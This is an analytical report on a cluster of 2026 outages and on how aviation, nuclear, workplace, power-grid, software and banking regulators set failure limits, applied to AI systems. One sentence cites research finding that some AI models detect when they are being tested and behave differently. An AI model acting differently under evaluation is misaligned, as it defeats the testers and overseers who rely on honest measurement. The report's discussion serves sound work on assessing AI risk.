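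The third possibility is coincidence. Suppose large outages happen independently, at an average of one a week. The chance of six or more in a given six days is then about 1 in 3,800. If we divide the year into 61 such periods, the chance that at least one contains six or more outages is under 2%. At an average of two a week, these chances rise to 1 in 120 and about 40%. So whether coincidence is plausible depends heavily on how many outages are normal, which depends on what people count. After the ground stop, reporters had more reason to cover problems they would usually ignore, such as the trouble some users had with Gmail and Marriott in the same week.

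These explanations partly overlap. If every bank is patching faster than usual, outages become more frequent everywhere, even though no outage causes another. So Clayton could be right that the failures were separate, and Moynihan could also be right about why there were so many. "Routine maintenance" and "technical issue" are vague enough to include a rushed security patch, and Rubio explained that patching can briefly disrupt a system.

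### What AI had to do with each outage

The patching explanation fits the two largest outages worst. Microsoft's defect was four months old, so a rushed fix that week did not create it, although Microsoft's account does not rule out that AI played a part in the July update. The ground stop began with new hardware. Duffy said a telecommunications provider had forced the FAA to replace the copper line. That replacement has no apparent connection with AI-found flaws.

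Some people also suspected SMART, an AI tool for managing air traffic that the FAA had expanded a few days earlier. Duffy denied that it was connected to the core radar and tracking systems. *Transportation Secretary Unable to Explain Why Air Traffic Control Systems Were Updated* (Tangermann, 2026) cites a journalist who had contacted 60 air traffic controllers and said that none of them believed the official story. Bedford later explained the failure step by step in testimony, without SMART playing any part, so the timing is now the only reason to suspect the tool.

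The case that AI played an indirect role is strongest for the banks, because of Moynihan's statement, but nobody has publicly identified a patch that took down Chase. Anonymous reports describe rushed patching at the NSA, but the agency itself mentioned routine maintenance. Apple has confirmed a bad update but not that AI was linked to it. Only the timing connects AI with United's problems.

### The dilemma of patching

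A patch changes software to close a security hole. Attackers can use the hole until an organisation installs the patch, but installing it without enough testing may break something else.

AI has probably made this choice harder. Lichtenberg reports that the number of software vulnerabilities published in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than twice the total for 2025. The median time between publication and the first attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. The records don't show which vulnerabilities AI found, but an analyst at VulnCheck, which counted them, attributes most of the increase to AI.

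A simple calculation shows how faster attackers change the best choice:

expected cost = (chance of attack per day × days of delay × loss from an attack) + (chance that the patch breaks the system × loss from an outage)

Suppose an attack would cost a firm $10 million and an outage $2 million. An untested patch breaks the system 5% of the time, compared with 2% after one day of testing and 0.5% after a week.

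| Delay before installing | Expected cost if the chance of attack is 0.1% a day | Expected cost if it is 1% a day |
|---|---|---|
| None | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| One day | $50,000 | $140,000 |
| One week | $80,000 | $710,000 |

The firm does best to test a patch for a day if attackers are slow, but if they are fast, it should install the patch at once and expect it to break the system one time in twenty. An outage caused by a hasty patch therefore doesn't prove that the decision was bad. But a firm that must install 40 such patches a year should expect two outages, and it may do worse if it installs several together. Ten patches form 45 pairs that could conflict, and when something breaks, engineers can't easily tell which patch to remove.

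One way to soften the choice is to rush only the urgent patches. Lichtenberg cites a recount of the vulnerability records, which found that the number of flaws flagged for urgent patching had not grown much. If the recount and the flags are both right, most of the extra patches can wait for proper testing.

An organisation can also make a failed patch less costly, for example by installing it at night. In the example, if this reduces the loss from an outage to $500,000, the expected cost of installing without delay drops from $100,000 to $25,000. In El Dorado, the FAA could have avoided a busy Friday afternoon by waiting a few hours. Duffy has since said the agency will reconsider the timing of such work.

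The FAA's larger programme involves a similar trade-off between keeping old equipment and making risky changes. In September the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, warned that the FAA was modernising at an "unprecedented speed". The FAA was managing 11,389 project schedules that nobody had combined. According to Silverman, the auditors warned that this lack of coordination could disrupt air traffic or prolong the use of outdated systems.

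### Safety and availability

The ground stop reduced availability, the share of time that a service works, to protect safety. The FAA's *Nationwide Ground Stop* says the order was issued "out of an abundance of caution". Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin defended the response before Congress on that basis. In *Tech outages are “gentle” compared to what could come* (Backus, 2026), Mullin says that more than 4,000 planes landed without a single incident and calls this "a great success".

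Mullin has a good point. The system failed the way its operators would want, because controllers stopped sending up more planes when they could no longer trust their instruments. But 4,000 safe landings are weak evidence that the afternoon was safe. Suppose the normal risk of an accident is one in a million landings and the radar trouble made it a hundred times higher. There would still be about a two in three chance that all 4,000 planes landed without an accident. An absence of lesser incidents is better evidence, because they are more common than accidents.

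Availability figures can also mislead. If the ground stop was the year's only interruption, flights could take off 99.95% of the time. But the stop fell on one Friday afternoon and evening, and it contributed to thousands of cancellations. The same lost time spread evenly over the year would come to 47 seconds a day, which passengers would hardly notice.

Stopping is also safe only for some services. A plane at the gate can wait, and so can an AI agent that pays invoices. But when a hospital or a power grid stops, the outage itself can harm the people who depend on it.

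### Four reactions

President Trump treated the outages as tolerable, telling reporters that "Things like that happen. It's fine." A reasonable argument for this view is that the systems recovered, and an organisation that never risked an outage could never replace its old equipment. But Trump did not compare the losses with the cost of avoiding them, and passengers and bank customers bore much of the loss without any say. He also wanted air traffic control to change. Two weeks after the ground stop, he called the system "ancient" in support of an overhaul for which Duffy now wants $50 billion.

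Mullin accepts the cancellations for a different reason, that they were necessary to keep passengers safe. This justifies stopping flights once the radar became unreliable, but not the installation that made stopping them necessary.

Brett Goldstein, a former Pentagon official who now teaches at Vanderbilt University, called the outages a "gentle" warning. "Every failure was an accident, and every system came back," Goldstein wrote, adding that one day they will not come back. Goldstein argues that an enemy will try to do deliberately what a contractor did by mistake, and wants national laboratories and AI companies to look for the worst weaknesses in aviation, power and payments. The ground stop supports the first part of this argument, because it showed that a fault at one remote site could disrupt most of the country's control centres. It gives less support to the prediction that some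 systems will not come back. An attacker, unlike a faulty router, might interfere with repairs, but defenders would also be looking for the attacker.

VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Trust, but prepare*, expect the disruption to last for months and advise households to protect passwords, keep some cash in case a bank is down for a day or two, and buy basic emergency supplies. These steps are a small-scale way to absorb failures, and they are cheap for most people. Families with no money to spare will find the advice hardest to follow, though they may need it most. Cash also helps only if shops can still sell things when their own computers are down.

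## Failure limits where lives are at stake

None of these four reactions compared the outages with a failure limit, meaning a stated rate, duration or size of failure beyond which a system counts as unacceptable. Aviation, nuclear power and workplace regulators have published such limits for failures that kill people. The numbers came from rough assumptions, although they look precise, and regulators combine them with a lot of engineering judgement. The limits are hard to apply to AI mainly because, for most AI systems, nobody can yet show whether the system meets them.

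### One failure in a billion flight hours

Under US guidance for airliners, any given catastrophic failure of an aircraft's systems should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. A catastrophic failure is one that kills several people and normally destroys the aircraft. An appendix to the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) traces the figure to British regulators' work on Concorde, which began in the 1960s. They took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and guessed that the aircraft's own systems caused 10% of them. Severe accidents from that source should therefore be rarer than one in 10 million hours. Adding up the probabilities of every hazard proved impractical, so the regulators assumed that an aircraft has at most 100 ways to fail catastrophically and gave each an equal share:

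10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

Vertical's *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments* starts from a different accident rate, about four per million hours in the 1970s. That would give a limit of 4 × 10⁻⁹, but in this version the regulators also wanted flying to become safer, so they rounded down to the same 10⁻⁹. In both versions the limit is a round number that someone chose, and a different guess about the 10% or the 100 would have changed it.

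The FAA allows less severe failures to happen more often:

| Severity | Effect on passengers | Highest acceptable rate per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Distress, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths | About 1 in a billion |

These rates apply to each way of failing separately. Suppose 1,000 aircraft of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, or 90 million hours in total. A catastrophic failure exactly at the limit would have about a 9% chance of happening at least once. If 100 different failures were all at the limit, we would expect nine crashes. The FAA does not treat its figures as goals for the accident rate. It has kept them unchanged since Concorde because aircraft designed using them, along with fail-safe techniques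 and non-numerical guidance, have been acceptably safe in service.

Aviation rules also require that, with narrow exceptions, no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the maker calculates that failure to be. If experience suggests that a failure can happen, a calculated rate below 10⁻⁹ doesn't excuse it. The FAA considers it infeasible to put probabilities on the mistakes of crews and maintenance workers, and it accepts that nobody can test a complex system exhaustively. For such systems, makers can instead use "development assurance", in which they write down what the system must do, check that the list is complete and correct, and verify that the design satisfies it. They have to be more rigorous where a failure would do more harm. Aviation therefore depends heavily on controlling how people build software, the part of an aircraft most like an AI system.

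### Nuclear power and everyday dangers

The US safety goals for nuclear power limit a reactor's risk relative to the other risks people nearby face. According to a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff paper, an average person near a plant should have a risk of prompt death from a reactor accident no greater than 0.1% of their risk of death from all other accidents. The plant's operation should also add no more than 0.1% to the risk of fatal cancer for people in the area. If other accidents kill 1 person in 2,000 each year and cancer kills 1 in 500, the limits are 1 in 2 million and 1 in 500,000 a year.

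A limit like this is easy to explain, and it becomes stricter as the rest of life gets safer. But nobody can check whether a plant meets it by counting deaths. Among 100,000 people living near a plant, we would expect about 200 cancer deaths a year, and the goal allows the plant to cause one more every five years. Ordinary variation from year to year would hide that increase. Engineers have to estimate the risk from models of how the plant could fail, so the accuracy of the estimate depends on the accuracy of the models.

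The goals also cover only deaths, but an accident that killed few people could still be a disaster if it forced a city to evacuate for decades. The NRC published the goals as a policy statement, not a regulation, but they have influenced its rules, including how it decides whether existing plants must make safety improvements.

### Britain's three bands

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), sorts risks into three bands in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). It treats a risk of death above 1 in 1,000 a year as unacceptable for almost any group of workers. For members of the public, who have the risk imposed on them, the limit is 1 in 10,000 a year. A risk below 1 in a million a year is "broadly acceptable" for both groups. Between these limits, a risk is tolerable only if whoever creates it has made it as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

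The Court of Appeal defined "reasonably practicable" in 1949 in *Edwards v National Coal Board*. An employer must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* gives two extreme examples. Spending £1 million to save five employees from bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, while spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is not. Between these extremes, the rule favours safety more than an ordinary cost-benefit comparison would. Suppose a precaution costs £5 million and would on average save one life, which the government values at £2 million. The precaution would fail an ordinary comparison, but under the British rule the employer must adopt it unless it can show that the cost is grossly disproportionate. The higher the original risk, the larger the gap between cost and benefit must be before HSE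 considers it gross.

HSE has a separate limit for accidents that kill many people at once. It considers an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site intolerable if the estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. This limit comes from a study of the chemical and fuel installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers judged the risk, after improvements, to be just tolerable. The limit is based on a political decision about one place, and HSE warns against applying it to very different hazards, such as a burst dam.

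HSE concedes that its upper limits for individuals "rarely bite". In 1999–2000, about 1 in 13,000 workers in farming, forestry and fishing on land died at work, far below the limit of 1 in 1,000. Public concern and the ALARP duty have more influence. The risk of death from domestic gas was about 1 in 1.5 million a year, in the lowest band, but HSE still took firm action against landlords who endangered their tenants by skipping cheap safety checks. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in 1993, Britain introduced licences for adventure activities even though the historical death rate was low. HSE said in June 2025 that it was reviewing its ALARP guidance for inspectors but did not intend to change the principles behind the three bands.

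The limits also depend on whether people have already committed to a project. HSE advises against most new housing near a chemical plant if a resident's risk of death would exceed 10 in a million a year, a limit ten times stricter than the one for the public in general. Refusing permission for unbuilt houses costs far less than making an existing site safer. The same reasoning favours setting limits on an AI system before hospitals or power companies reorganise their work around it.

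### Inferring acceptable risk from behaviour

One way to set a numerical limit is to look at the risks people already take. In *Social benefit versus technological risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr assumed that society had reached an acceptable balance between technology's benefits and accidental deaths through trial and error, so he looked for patterns in the statistics. People seemed to accept voluntary risks, such as skiing, that were about 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones. Acceptable risk also seemed to rise with roughly the cube of the benefit, so an activity twice as beneficial could be eight times as dangerous and still be accepted. People seemed to use the risk of dying from disease as a yardstick for how much other risk to accept.

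A reanalysis of the same data did not support Starr's formulas. Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, found that for voluntary activities risk rose with the 1.8th power of the benefit, not the cube. For involuntary activities Starr had only four data points, and one of them, natural hazards, had no benefit figure. The other three gave roughly a sixth power. The refitted curves for voluntary and involuntary risks crossed, which makes any single ratio between them, such as 1,000, speculative. The results also depended on how Starr valued the benefits. He valued electricity at about $1,000 per person a year, but Otway and Cohen showed that another reasonable method gave about $100.

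Starr attached caveats to his formulas, and his approach has one advantage over surveys: it uses decisions with consequences, whereas someone answering a survey can demand perfect safety without giving anything up. But accident statistics show what people put up with, which may differ from what they would agree to. Miners in the 1960s may have known little about the danger, or had no other job to go to. Much of the risk that Starr counted as accepted may have been risk that people didn't understand or couldn't avoid.

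### Asking people what they accept

In *How safe is safe enough?*, Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues (1978) directly asked 76 people from the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, to judge the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies, and to say how much safer or riskier each could acceptably be. The participants considered most of the current risks too high, so they did not think society had already found the right balance. They also rated each risk on nine characteristics, such as whether people take it voluntarily and whether they can control it. These mostly reduced to two factors, "dread" for risks that feel frightening and could kill many people at once, and "unknown" for risks that are new, delayed or poorly understood. Both helped to predict how much risk people would accept for a given benefit.

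*What makes risk acceptable?* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016) repeated the 1978 study online with 75 Americans. The ranking of the 30 risks had barely changed in 35 years, and the same two factors explained it. Dread had become more important, and it now included whether a risk was involuntary and uncontrollable. The 1978 finding that people accepted somewhat more risk from more beneficial activities did not replicate.

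The answers would also be hard to turn into a limit. On average, the later participants thought commercial flying could be slightly riskier than it was, while nuclear power should be about two and a half times safer. They thought handguns, which they rated the most dangerous item on the list, were about safe enough already, but that skiing needed to be 7 to 12 times safer. With so few participants, a handful of extreme answers can shift these averages a lot.

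I would expect regulators to get more help from this research on which risks to treat strictly than on how strictly to treat them.

British limits are stricter for the public than for workers, as the work of both Starr and Fischhoff and colleagues would suggest, but by a factor of 10 rather than 1,000. The size of such a factor is a political choice, as it was at Canvey Island.

If these findings carry over to AI, the public will probably want it to fail less often than the people it replaces. A patient whose scan goes to an AI system has usually not chosen it and cannot control it, and the technology is new. Mishra and colleagues note that users often expect lower error rates from AI than from people. That preference is understandable, but it can lead to more deaths. Suppose radiologists miss 8 in every 100 tumours and an AI tool misses 5. If a regulator requires the tool to be ten times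 better than a radiologist, hospitals will not be able to use it, and radiologists will miss 3 more tumours in every 100 than the tool would have.

### Thresholds for frontier AI

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading AI companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks from their models would be "intolerable" unless reduced. HSE uses the same word, but most of the thresholds that companies have published describe what a model can do, not how often it may cause harm. For example, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 has a threshold for models that could give novices meaningful help in making known biological or chemical weapons. The framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but sets no limit on its yearly probability.

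Governments have mostly avoided probabilities too. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, which doesn't measure the harm the model might cause. The EU's 2025 code of practice leaves companies to define their own risk tiers and to justify accepting whatever risk remains. California's SB 53, also from 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. That is close to HSE's threshold of 50 deaths, but California doesn't specify a frequency as HSE does.

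In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung proposed a form for numerical limits but left the amounts open. For example, a model might not be allowed to raise the probability of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a given number of percentage points. The researchers consider such limits more principled than capability thresholds but much harder to assess reliably, so they recommend that companies use them to choose capability thresholds and then base most decisions on the capability thresholds.

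The risk is hard to assess partly because it depends on how many people would attempt an attack. Suppose 100 people a year would try to make a biological weapon, and a model raises each one's chance of success from 0.01% to 0.1%. The expected frequency of successful attacks would rise from one a century to one a decade. Testing the model can help estimate the change in each person's chance of success, but not how many people would try. If only 10 people a year tried with the model's help, they would succeed about once a century, and if 1,000 did, about once a year.

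### What a numerical limit needs

A limit on a failure rate is useful only if the rate is fairly stable. Aircraft parts wear out slowly and in ways engineers have seen before. AI systems change faster, as Mishra and colleagues point out. Each new version is supposed to be better than the last, but even an unchanged model can get worse as the world around it changes. For example, a model trained to judge the mood of social media posts will make more mistakes as slang changes. When failures involve misuse, the rate also depends on how attackers adapt.

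Regulators also need to know how bad each failure would be. The FAA can say what happens to an aircraft when a given system fails, but the developer of a general-purpose model can't say how much harm a wrong answer will do, because an incorrect drug dose is harmless in a novel and could be fatal in a prescription. A hospital that uses the model to check prescriptions can judge the harm much better, which suggests setting limits for particular uses rather than for the model as a whole.

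The evidence should come from someone with no stake in the result, but AI developers still do much of the testing of their own models. Bengio and colleagues report that some models can tell when they are being tested and behave differently, which is a problem even for independent testers. Aircraft inspectors don't have this problem, because a hydraulic pump works the same way whether or not anyone is inspecting it.

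### Counting failure-free hours

Suppose a system fails at random at a constant rate of λ failures an hour. The probability that it runs for *T* hours without failing is e^(−λ*T*). To support a claim that the rate is below λ with 95% confidence, a test must last long enough that a system failing at that rate would have only a 5% chance of passing:

e^(−λ*T*) = 0.05, so *T* ≈ 3/λ

| Claimed failure rate per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time with one copy | Time with 10,000 copies |
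|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4 months | 18 minutes |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 34 years | 30 hours |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 3,400 years | 4 months |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 34 years |

A single failure during the test raises the required test time from 3/λ to about 4.7/λ. This kind of testing is impractical for rare disasters. If California adopted HSE's limit of 1 in 5,000 a year for incidents that kill 50 people, a developer would need 15,000 years of operation without such an incident to support the claim by experience alone.

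Aircraft makers can't wait 342,000 years either, so they calculate a system's failure rate from the rates of its parts. Suppose an aircraft needs only one of two pumps, and each pump fails once in 100,000 hours. If the pumps fail independently, the probability that both fail during a one-hour flight is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰, which is within the limit. The maker needs only 300,000 failure-free hours to support the failure rate for each pump. But if even 1% of each pump's failures have a cause that disables both, the pair fails about once in 10 million hours, 100 times too often. The FAA therefore expects makers to look for shared causes, such as fire, lightning and maintenance errors. Using two AI models to back each other up in this way would work poorly, because different models so often make the same mistakes.

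A developer can test AI faster than aircraft by running many copies at once. A million copies would accumulate 3 billion hours in about four months. But the copies share the same weaknesses, and the test can't show how they would handle an unusual input that none of them receives. Reviewers may also miss failures. If they catch only 60%, the hours needed rise from 3 billion to 5 billion. An update can also introduce new faults, so strictly speaking, the count should restart with each version. Even with a million copies, a developer that replaces its model every four months wouldn't have 3 billion hours of evidence until it was retiring the model.

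Less demanding limits on narrow tasks are practical to test. Suppose a hospital wants an AI system that checks prescriptions to miss a dangerous dose no more than once in 10,000 prescriptions. By the same arithmetic, pharmacists would need to review about 30,000 typical prescriptions and find no dangerous miss. A large hospital could do that in a few months and use the same prescriptions to test later versions, as long as the developer had not trained on them. The limit would still need to account for scale. If hospitals across a country used the system for a million prescriptions a day, a rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean 100 dangerous misses a day unless pharmacists caught them.

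For general-purpose models and agents, the British duty to do what is reasonably practicable may be more useful than a numerical failure limit. Where a new technology has no established good practice, HSE expects firms to follow existing practice where it applies, then take further precautions unless the cost is grossly disproportionate. A firm that let an AI agent delete files without keeping copies would have to explain why, given how little copies cost, but it would not have to prove that the agent fails less than once in a billion hours.

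A firm could meet this duty by taking every practicable precaution and still leave people facing a very high risk. The unacceptable band covers such cases, and regulators can sometimes put an activity there without a precise estimate of the risk. In 1967 Britain banned the manufacture and use of 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen, because workers' exposure was so difficult to control. A regulator could likewise keep an AI system out of a dangerous job if nobody can show that the available safeguards would work, even without knowing the system's failure rate.

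## Failure limits for power, software and banking

Most interruptions to electricity, websites and payments kill nobody, so operators can openly plan for some. Interruptions are also common enough for operators to count them, unlike the one-in-a-billion failures that aircraft makers have to rule out by calculation. Power grids, software companies and British banks each have a limit on interruptions, and each limit measures something different. These limits work reasonably well for an AI service that stops, but much less well for one that keeps running and gives wrong answers. The British banking rules at least count wrong answers as a failure.

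### How much shortage a power grid allows

A grid can fail because it has too few power stations for a cold evening, or because a component suddenly breaks. Planners have a separate rule for each problem.

Much of North America uses the one-day-in-ten-years standard for power shortages caused by a lack of capacity. Planners simulate many combinations of weather, demand and breakdowns, and arrange enough capacity that supply falls short on no more than one day in ten years on average. A ten-minute shortage and a ten-hour shortage both count as one day. If a typical shortage lasts four hours, the standard allows about 0.4 hours of shortage a year. The standard is a round number, like aviation's one in a billion, and did not come from an estimate of what a blackout costs.

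To prepare for sudden breakdowns, grid operators follow a rule called N−1, which requires the grid to keep working after it loses any one major component, such as its largest generator or a transmission line. Suppose three lines bring power into a city, and each can carry 500 megawatts (MW). Together they could deliver 1,500 MW, but the operator normally limits them to 1,000 MW, leaving a third of the capacity unused, so that two lines could carry the full load if the third failed.

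N−1 is easy to check because nobody has to estimate how likely each failure is. But it gives much less protection when two components fail together. In August 2019, lightning struck a transmission line north of London, and a wind farm and a gas-fired power station both lost output almost immediately. More than a million customers lost power. Their supply was back within an hour, but the rail network took much longer to recover, partly because some trains had shut down and only a technician could restart them. Britain had plenty of power stations that afternoon, so a stricter capacity standard would not have helped.

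### Where Britain's three hours come from

Great Britain based its electricity capacity standard on costs. The UK government's *Reliability Standard Methodology* (2013) compares two of them. One is the value of lost load, the estimated cost to users of each unit of electricity they wanted but did not get. The other is the cost of the cheapest new power station for rare peaks in demand, a gas turbine at £47.18 per kilowatt of capacity a year.

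The extra turbine helps only in hours when supply would otherwise fall short. In each of those hours, one more MW provides one megawatt-hour (MWh), which users value at £16,950. If planners expected five hours of shortage a year, another MW would save users £84,750, well above its cost. If they expected one hour, it would save only £16,950 and waste money. The two amounts balance when:

tolerated hours of shortage = yearly cost of extra capacity ÷ value of lost load = £47,180 ÷ £16,950 ≈ 2.8 hours a year

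The official standard is three hours. In 2013 France also had a target of three hours, the Netherlands four and Ireland eight.

The cost of a turbine is fairly easy to find out, but the value of lost load came from a survey. The consultancy London Economics asked households and small businesses to choose between outages that differed in length, timing and the sum of money attached. As is common in such surveys, people wanted more money to accept an outage than they would pay to avoid one. The government used the higher figures, £10,290 per lost MWh for households and £35,490 for small businesses, reasoning that people feel they already own a reliable supply. Combining these values with high and low estimates of the turbine's cost gives a range of 0.9 to 6.4 hours.

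A single value also hides differences between outages. An expert panel told the UK government (2015) that the value depends on how long and severe an outage is, how often outages happen and how much warning people get. An hour without power costs a restaurant far more on a Saturday evening than on a Monday morning.

Three hours of shortage can pass without a blackout, because the operator can first lower the voltage slightly, ask generators for their maximum output and import more power. It disconnects customers only in exceptional circumstances. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Panel of Technical Experts Report on the NESO Electricity Capacity Report 2026* (2026) notes that the official count of hours starts when the operator begins these emergency measures, but the value of lost load seems to reflect the cost of disconnection. If most hours of shortage cost users less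 than a disconnection, the same formula would justify allowing more than three hours.

The government has bought more security than the standard implies. According to the UK government's *Panel of Technical Experts Report* (2024), the operator recommended enough capacity in 2024 to limit shortages to about 0.1 hours in its central forecast. At the 2013 turbine cost, that would make economic sense only if users valued a lost MWh at about £470,000, or 28 times the survey figure. Part of the extra capacity is insurance in case the central forecast is wrong. But the 2026 panel noted that the operator's reputation suffers in a blackout while consumers pay for any spare capacity, so we would expect it to be cautious. The panel found no evidence that the operator had substantially exploited its position, but it called for a review of the standard, whose two inputs are more than ten years old.

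### Error budgets

Google's *Embracing Risk* explains why the company doesn't try to make its services 100% reliable. Someone whose phone works 99% of the time can't tell whether a website works 99.99% or 99.999% of the time, and each step up in reliability may cost 100 times as much as the last. So product managers choose a target below 100%, and the amount of failure it allows is the service's error budget. For a service with 99.9% availability over 30 days:

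30 × 24 × 60 minutes × 0.001 = 43.2 minutes of downtime

Developers can release new versions while some of the error budget remains. Once it runs out, releases stop and engineers work on reliability. This gives developers a reason to care about testing, since an outage delays their own launches. Stopping releases also removes a common cause of failure. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) attributes roughly 70% of Google's outages to changes. The policy still allows security patches and the most urgent fixes during a freeze.

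The target depends on the service. In 2006 Google gave YouTube a lower target than its products for businesses, because YouTube needed new features more. *Embracing Risk* also shows how to decide whether a higher target is worthwhile. If a service earns $1 million, raising its availability from 99.9% to 99.99% protects about $900 of revenue, so Google should spend no more than that on the improvement. Unlike the British electricity formula, this calculation leaves out users' own losses.

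An average can also hide one long outage, as it would have with the November ground stop. A 99.9% target allows 8.8 hours of downtime a year. If those hours came all at once, a hospital could be without its AI triage service for a whole shift. Google usually counts failed requests instead of minutes, but that can hide concentrated failures too. If 1,000 hospitals send equal numbers of requests, one of them could get no answers for a month and the service could still meet its 99.9% target.

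The penalty doesn't grow much with the length of the outage either. Thurgood's policy covers the previous four weeks, for which a 99.9% target allows about 40 minutes of downtime. A 41-minute outage and a ten-hour outage would each stop releases for about four weeks, assuming nothing else went wrong. When a company resets the budget every calendar month, the date of an outage can matter more than its severity. A Google blog post (2018) explained that a team that exceeds the budget on the first day must stop releases for the whole month, while one that exceeds it on day 28 may not have to stop at all. Thurgood's policy partly makes up for this by requiring a review of any single incident that uses more than 20% of the budget.

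### Impact tolerances

British financial regulators limit the length of a single disruption. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) supervises the soundness of banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) protects their customers and the markets. Both require firms to list their important business services, such as making payments, and to set an "impact tolerance" for each. This is the longest disruption the firm could tolerate, sometimes combined with a number or value of transactions. The FCA's *Building operational resilience* places the tolerance at the point where a disruption would first cause intolerable harm to consumers or put the market at risk.

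Firms have to assume that a disruption will happen, and the PRA tells them to ignore its cause and probability when they set the tolerance. A bank therefore can't avoid preparing by arguing that a particular disaster is very unlikely. This is almost the opposite of how grid planners work. Each firm then identifies the people, technology and suppliers that the service needs, and tests whether it could recover in time from "severe but plausible" scenarios. Firms had until 31 March 2025 to ensure they could stay within their tolerances. They remain responsible even when a supplier causes the disruption.

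The PRA gives the example of a firm that holds securities for investment managers. After six hours of disruption, its customers might suffer harm because they cannot settle trades. After eight hours, the damage to its reputation might threaten the firm. The firm can therefore set a six-hour tolerance for the FCA and an eight-hour one for the PRA, and it meets both by staying within six hours.

Firms also ignore frequency when they set these limits. A bank with a 24-hour tolerance could in theory be down for 23 hours every week without exceeding it, although its service would be available only 86% of the time. An error budget would reveal this immediately. A firm that wants to control both frequent short outages and rare long ones needs both kinds of limit.

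Tolerances that firms set individually may also miss failures that hit many firms at once. King (2026) reports in *Google Cloud outage causes disruption across UK banks* that an outage on 20 October 2026 affected customers of Barclays, Bank of Scotland, HSBC, Lloyds and Revolut. Neely (2026), in *Revolut and the Google Cloud outage*, traces the outage to a power problem in one part of Google's London operations and says Revolut's app and cards were still not fully working at 5 p.m. Each bank might have stayed within its own tolerance even if a customer with accounts at two of them had no way to pay.

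Since 2021, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee has had a system-wide tolerance for disruption, under which payments should go through by the end of the day they are due. Firms are now testing how they would cope with disruption at a cloud provider, and the Bank will publish the findings in summer 2027, according to its *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)*. Many countries would have little to fall back on if payments failed. In a survey of 25 central banks, 92% said offline ways to pay were unavailable or limited, according to *Central banks call a 24-hour payments outage a 'critical or significant' threat* (Tronco, 2026).

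### Who sets each limit and what happens after a breach

| | British electricity standard | Error budget | Impact tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets it | Government | The company that runs the service | The firm, with its board's approval, under regulators' rules |
| What it counts | Expected hours of shortage in a year | Failed requests or minutes of downtime over a few weeks or months | Length of one disruption, sometimes with the number or value of transactions |
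| What it can hide | How large or long each shortage is | One long outage, or one customer who gets no service | Frequent short outages |
| What happens after a breach | Government can buy more capacity for later years | New releases stop | The firm tells the regulator and fixes the weakness |

A breach of the electricity standard is hard to recognise, because the three hours are an average over many possible years. A winter with ten hours of shortage might mean the government bought too little capacity, or only that the weather was unusually bad. By contrast, a software team can see from its monitoring how much of its error budget is left.

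Software companies have the most freedom to change their limits. *Embracing Risk* says a team struggling to launch new features may choose a looser target. A bank's board also sets its own limit, but the bank has to justify it in writing and supervisors can challenge it. An AI provider that sells to hospitals and banks can generally choose its target the way Google does, even though most of the harm from an outage may fall on its customers.

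### Applying the limits to payment screening

Suppose a bank uses an AI system to check every payment for fraud and links to sanctioned people. If the system stops, payments must wait until staff can check them.

The bank can use the electricity formula to decide how many standby staff to keep. Suppose a trained reviewer costs £45,000 a year and can check 20 payments an hour, and each delayed payment costs customers £150. The reviewer saves £3,000 in each hour of an outage, so the bank should tolerate up to 45,000 ÷ 3,000 = 15 hours of outages a year before hiring one. If the AI system is available 99.9% of the time, it will be down for about 8.8 hours a year, so the reviewer isn't worth the cost. But some payments are much more urgent, such as those for house purchases. If delaying one costs the people involved £2,000, a reviewer who handles only those saves £40,000 an hour and is worth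 hiring if outages exceed about 1.1 hours a year. The bank should probably keep a few reviewers for urgent payments and let the rest wait.

With an error budget, the bank might allow 0.1% of checks to fail, or 1,000 errors if it screens a million payments in four weeks. Freezing releases may help less than it does with ordinary software, because fraudsters change their methods and a screening model that nobody updates can get worse. If the bank rents the model from an AI company, the provider might also change it during the bank's freeze. A sensible policy would allow updates against new kinds of fraud during a freeze, as Thurgood's policy does for security patches.

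Under the British rules, the AI system wouldn't count as an important business service, because customers don't use it directly. But the PRA expects firms to consider every step a service depends on, and a payment cannot leave until the check is done. If the bank's tolerance is the end of the day, it would have to show that it could clear enough payments by then even if the AI system had been off since the morning. In trying to show this, the bank could discover that its standby staff had forgotten the procedure, or that the backup system used the same model.

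### When the system is running but wrong

Now suppose that the AI system never goes down, but fails in other ways. Out of a million payments, it times out on 200, blocks 3,000 legitimate ones and clears 600 that it should have stopped. Ordinary monitoring would record only the 200 timeouts, a fifth of the budget, but the system made 3,800 errors, almost four times the budget. Customers will complain about many of the blocked payments. But victims of fraud may take weeks to notice a bad payment, and the sender and recipient of a payment that breaches sanctions have little reason to report it.

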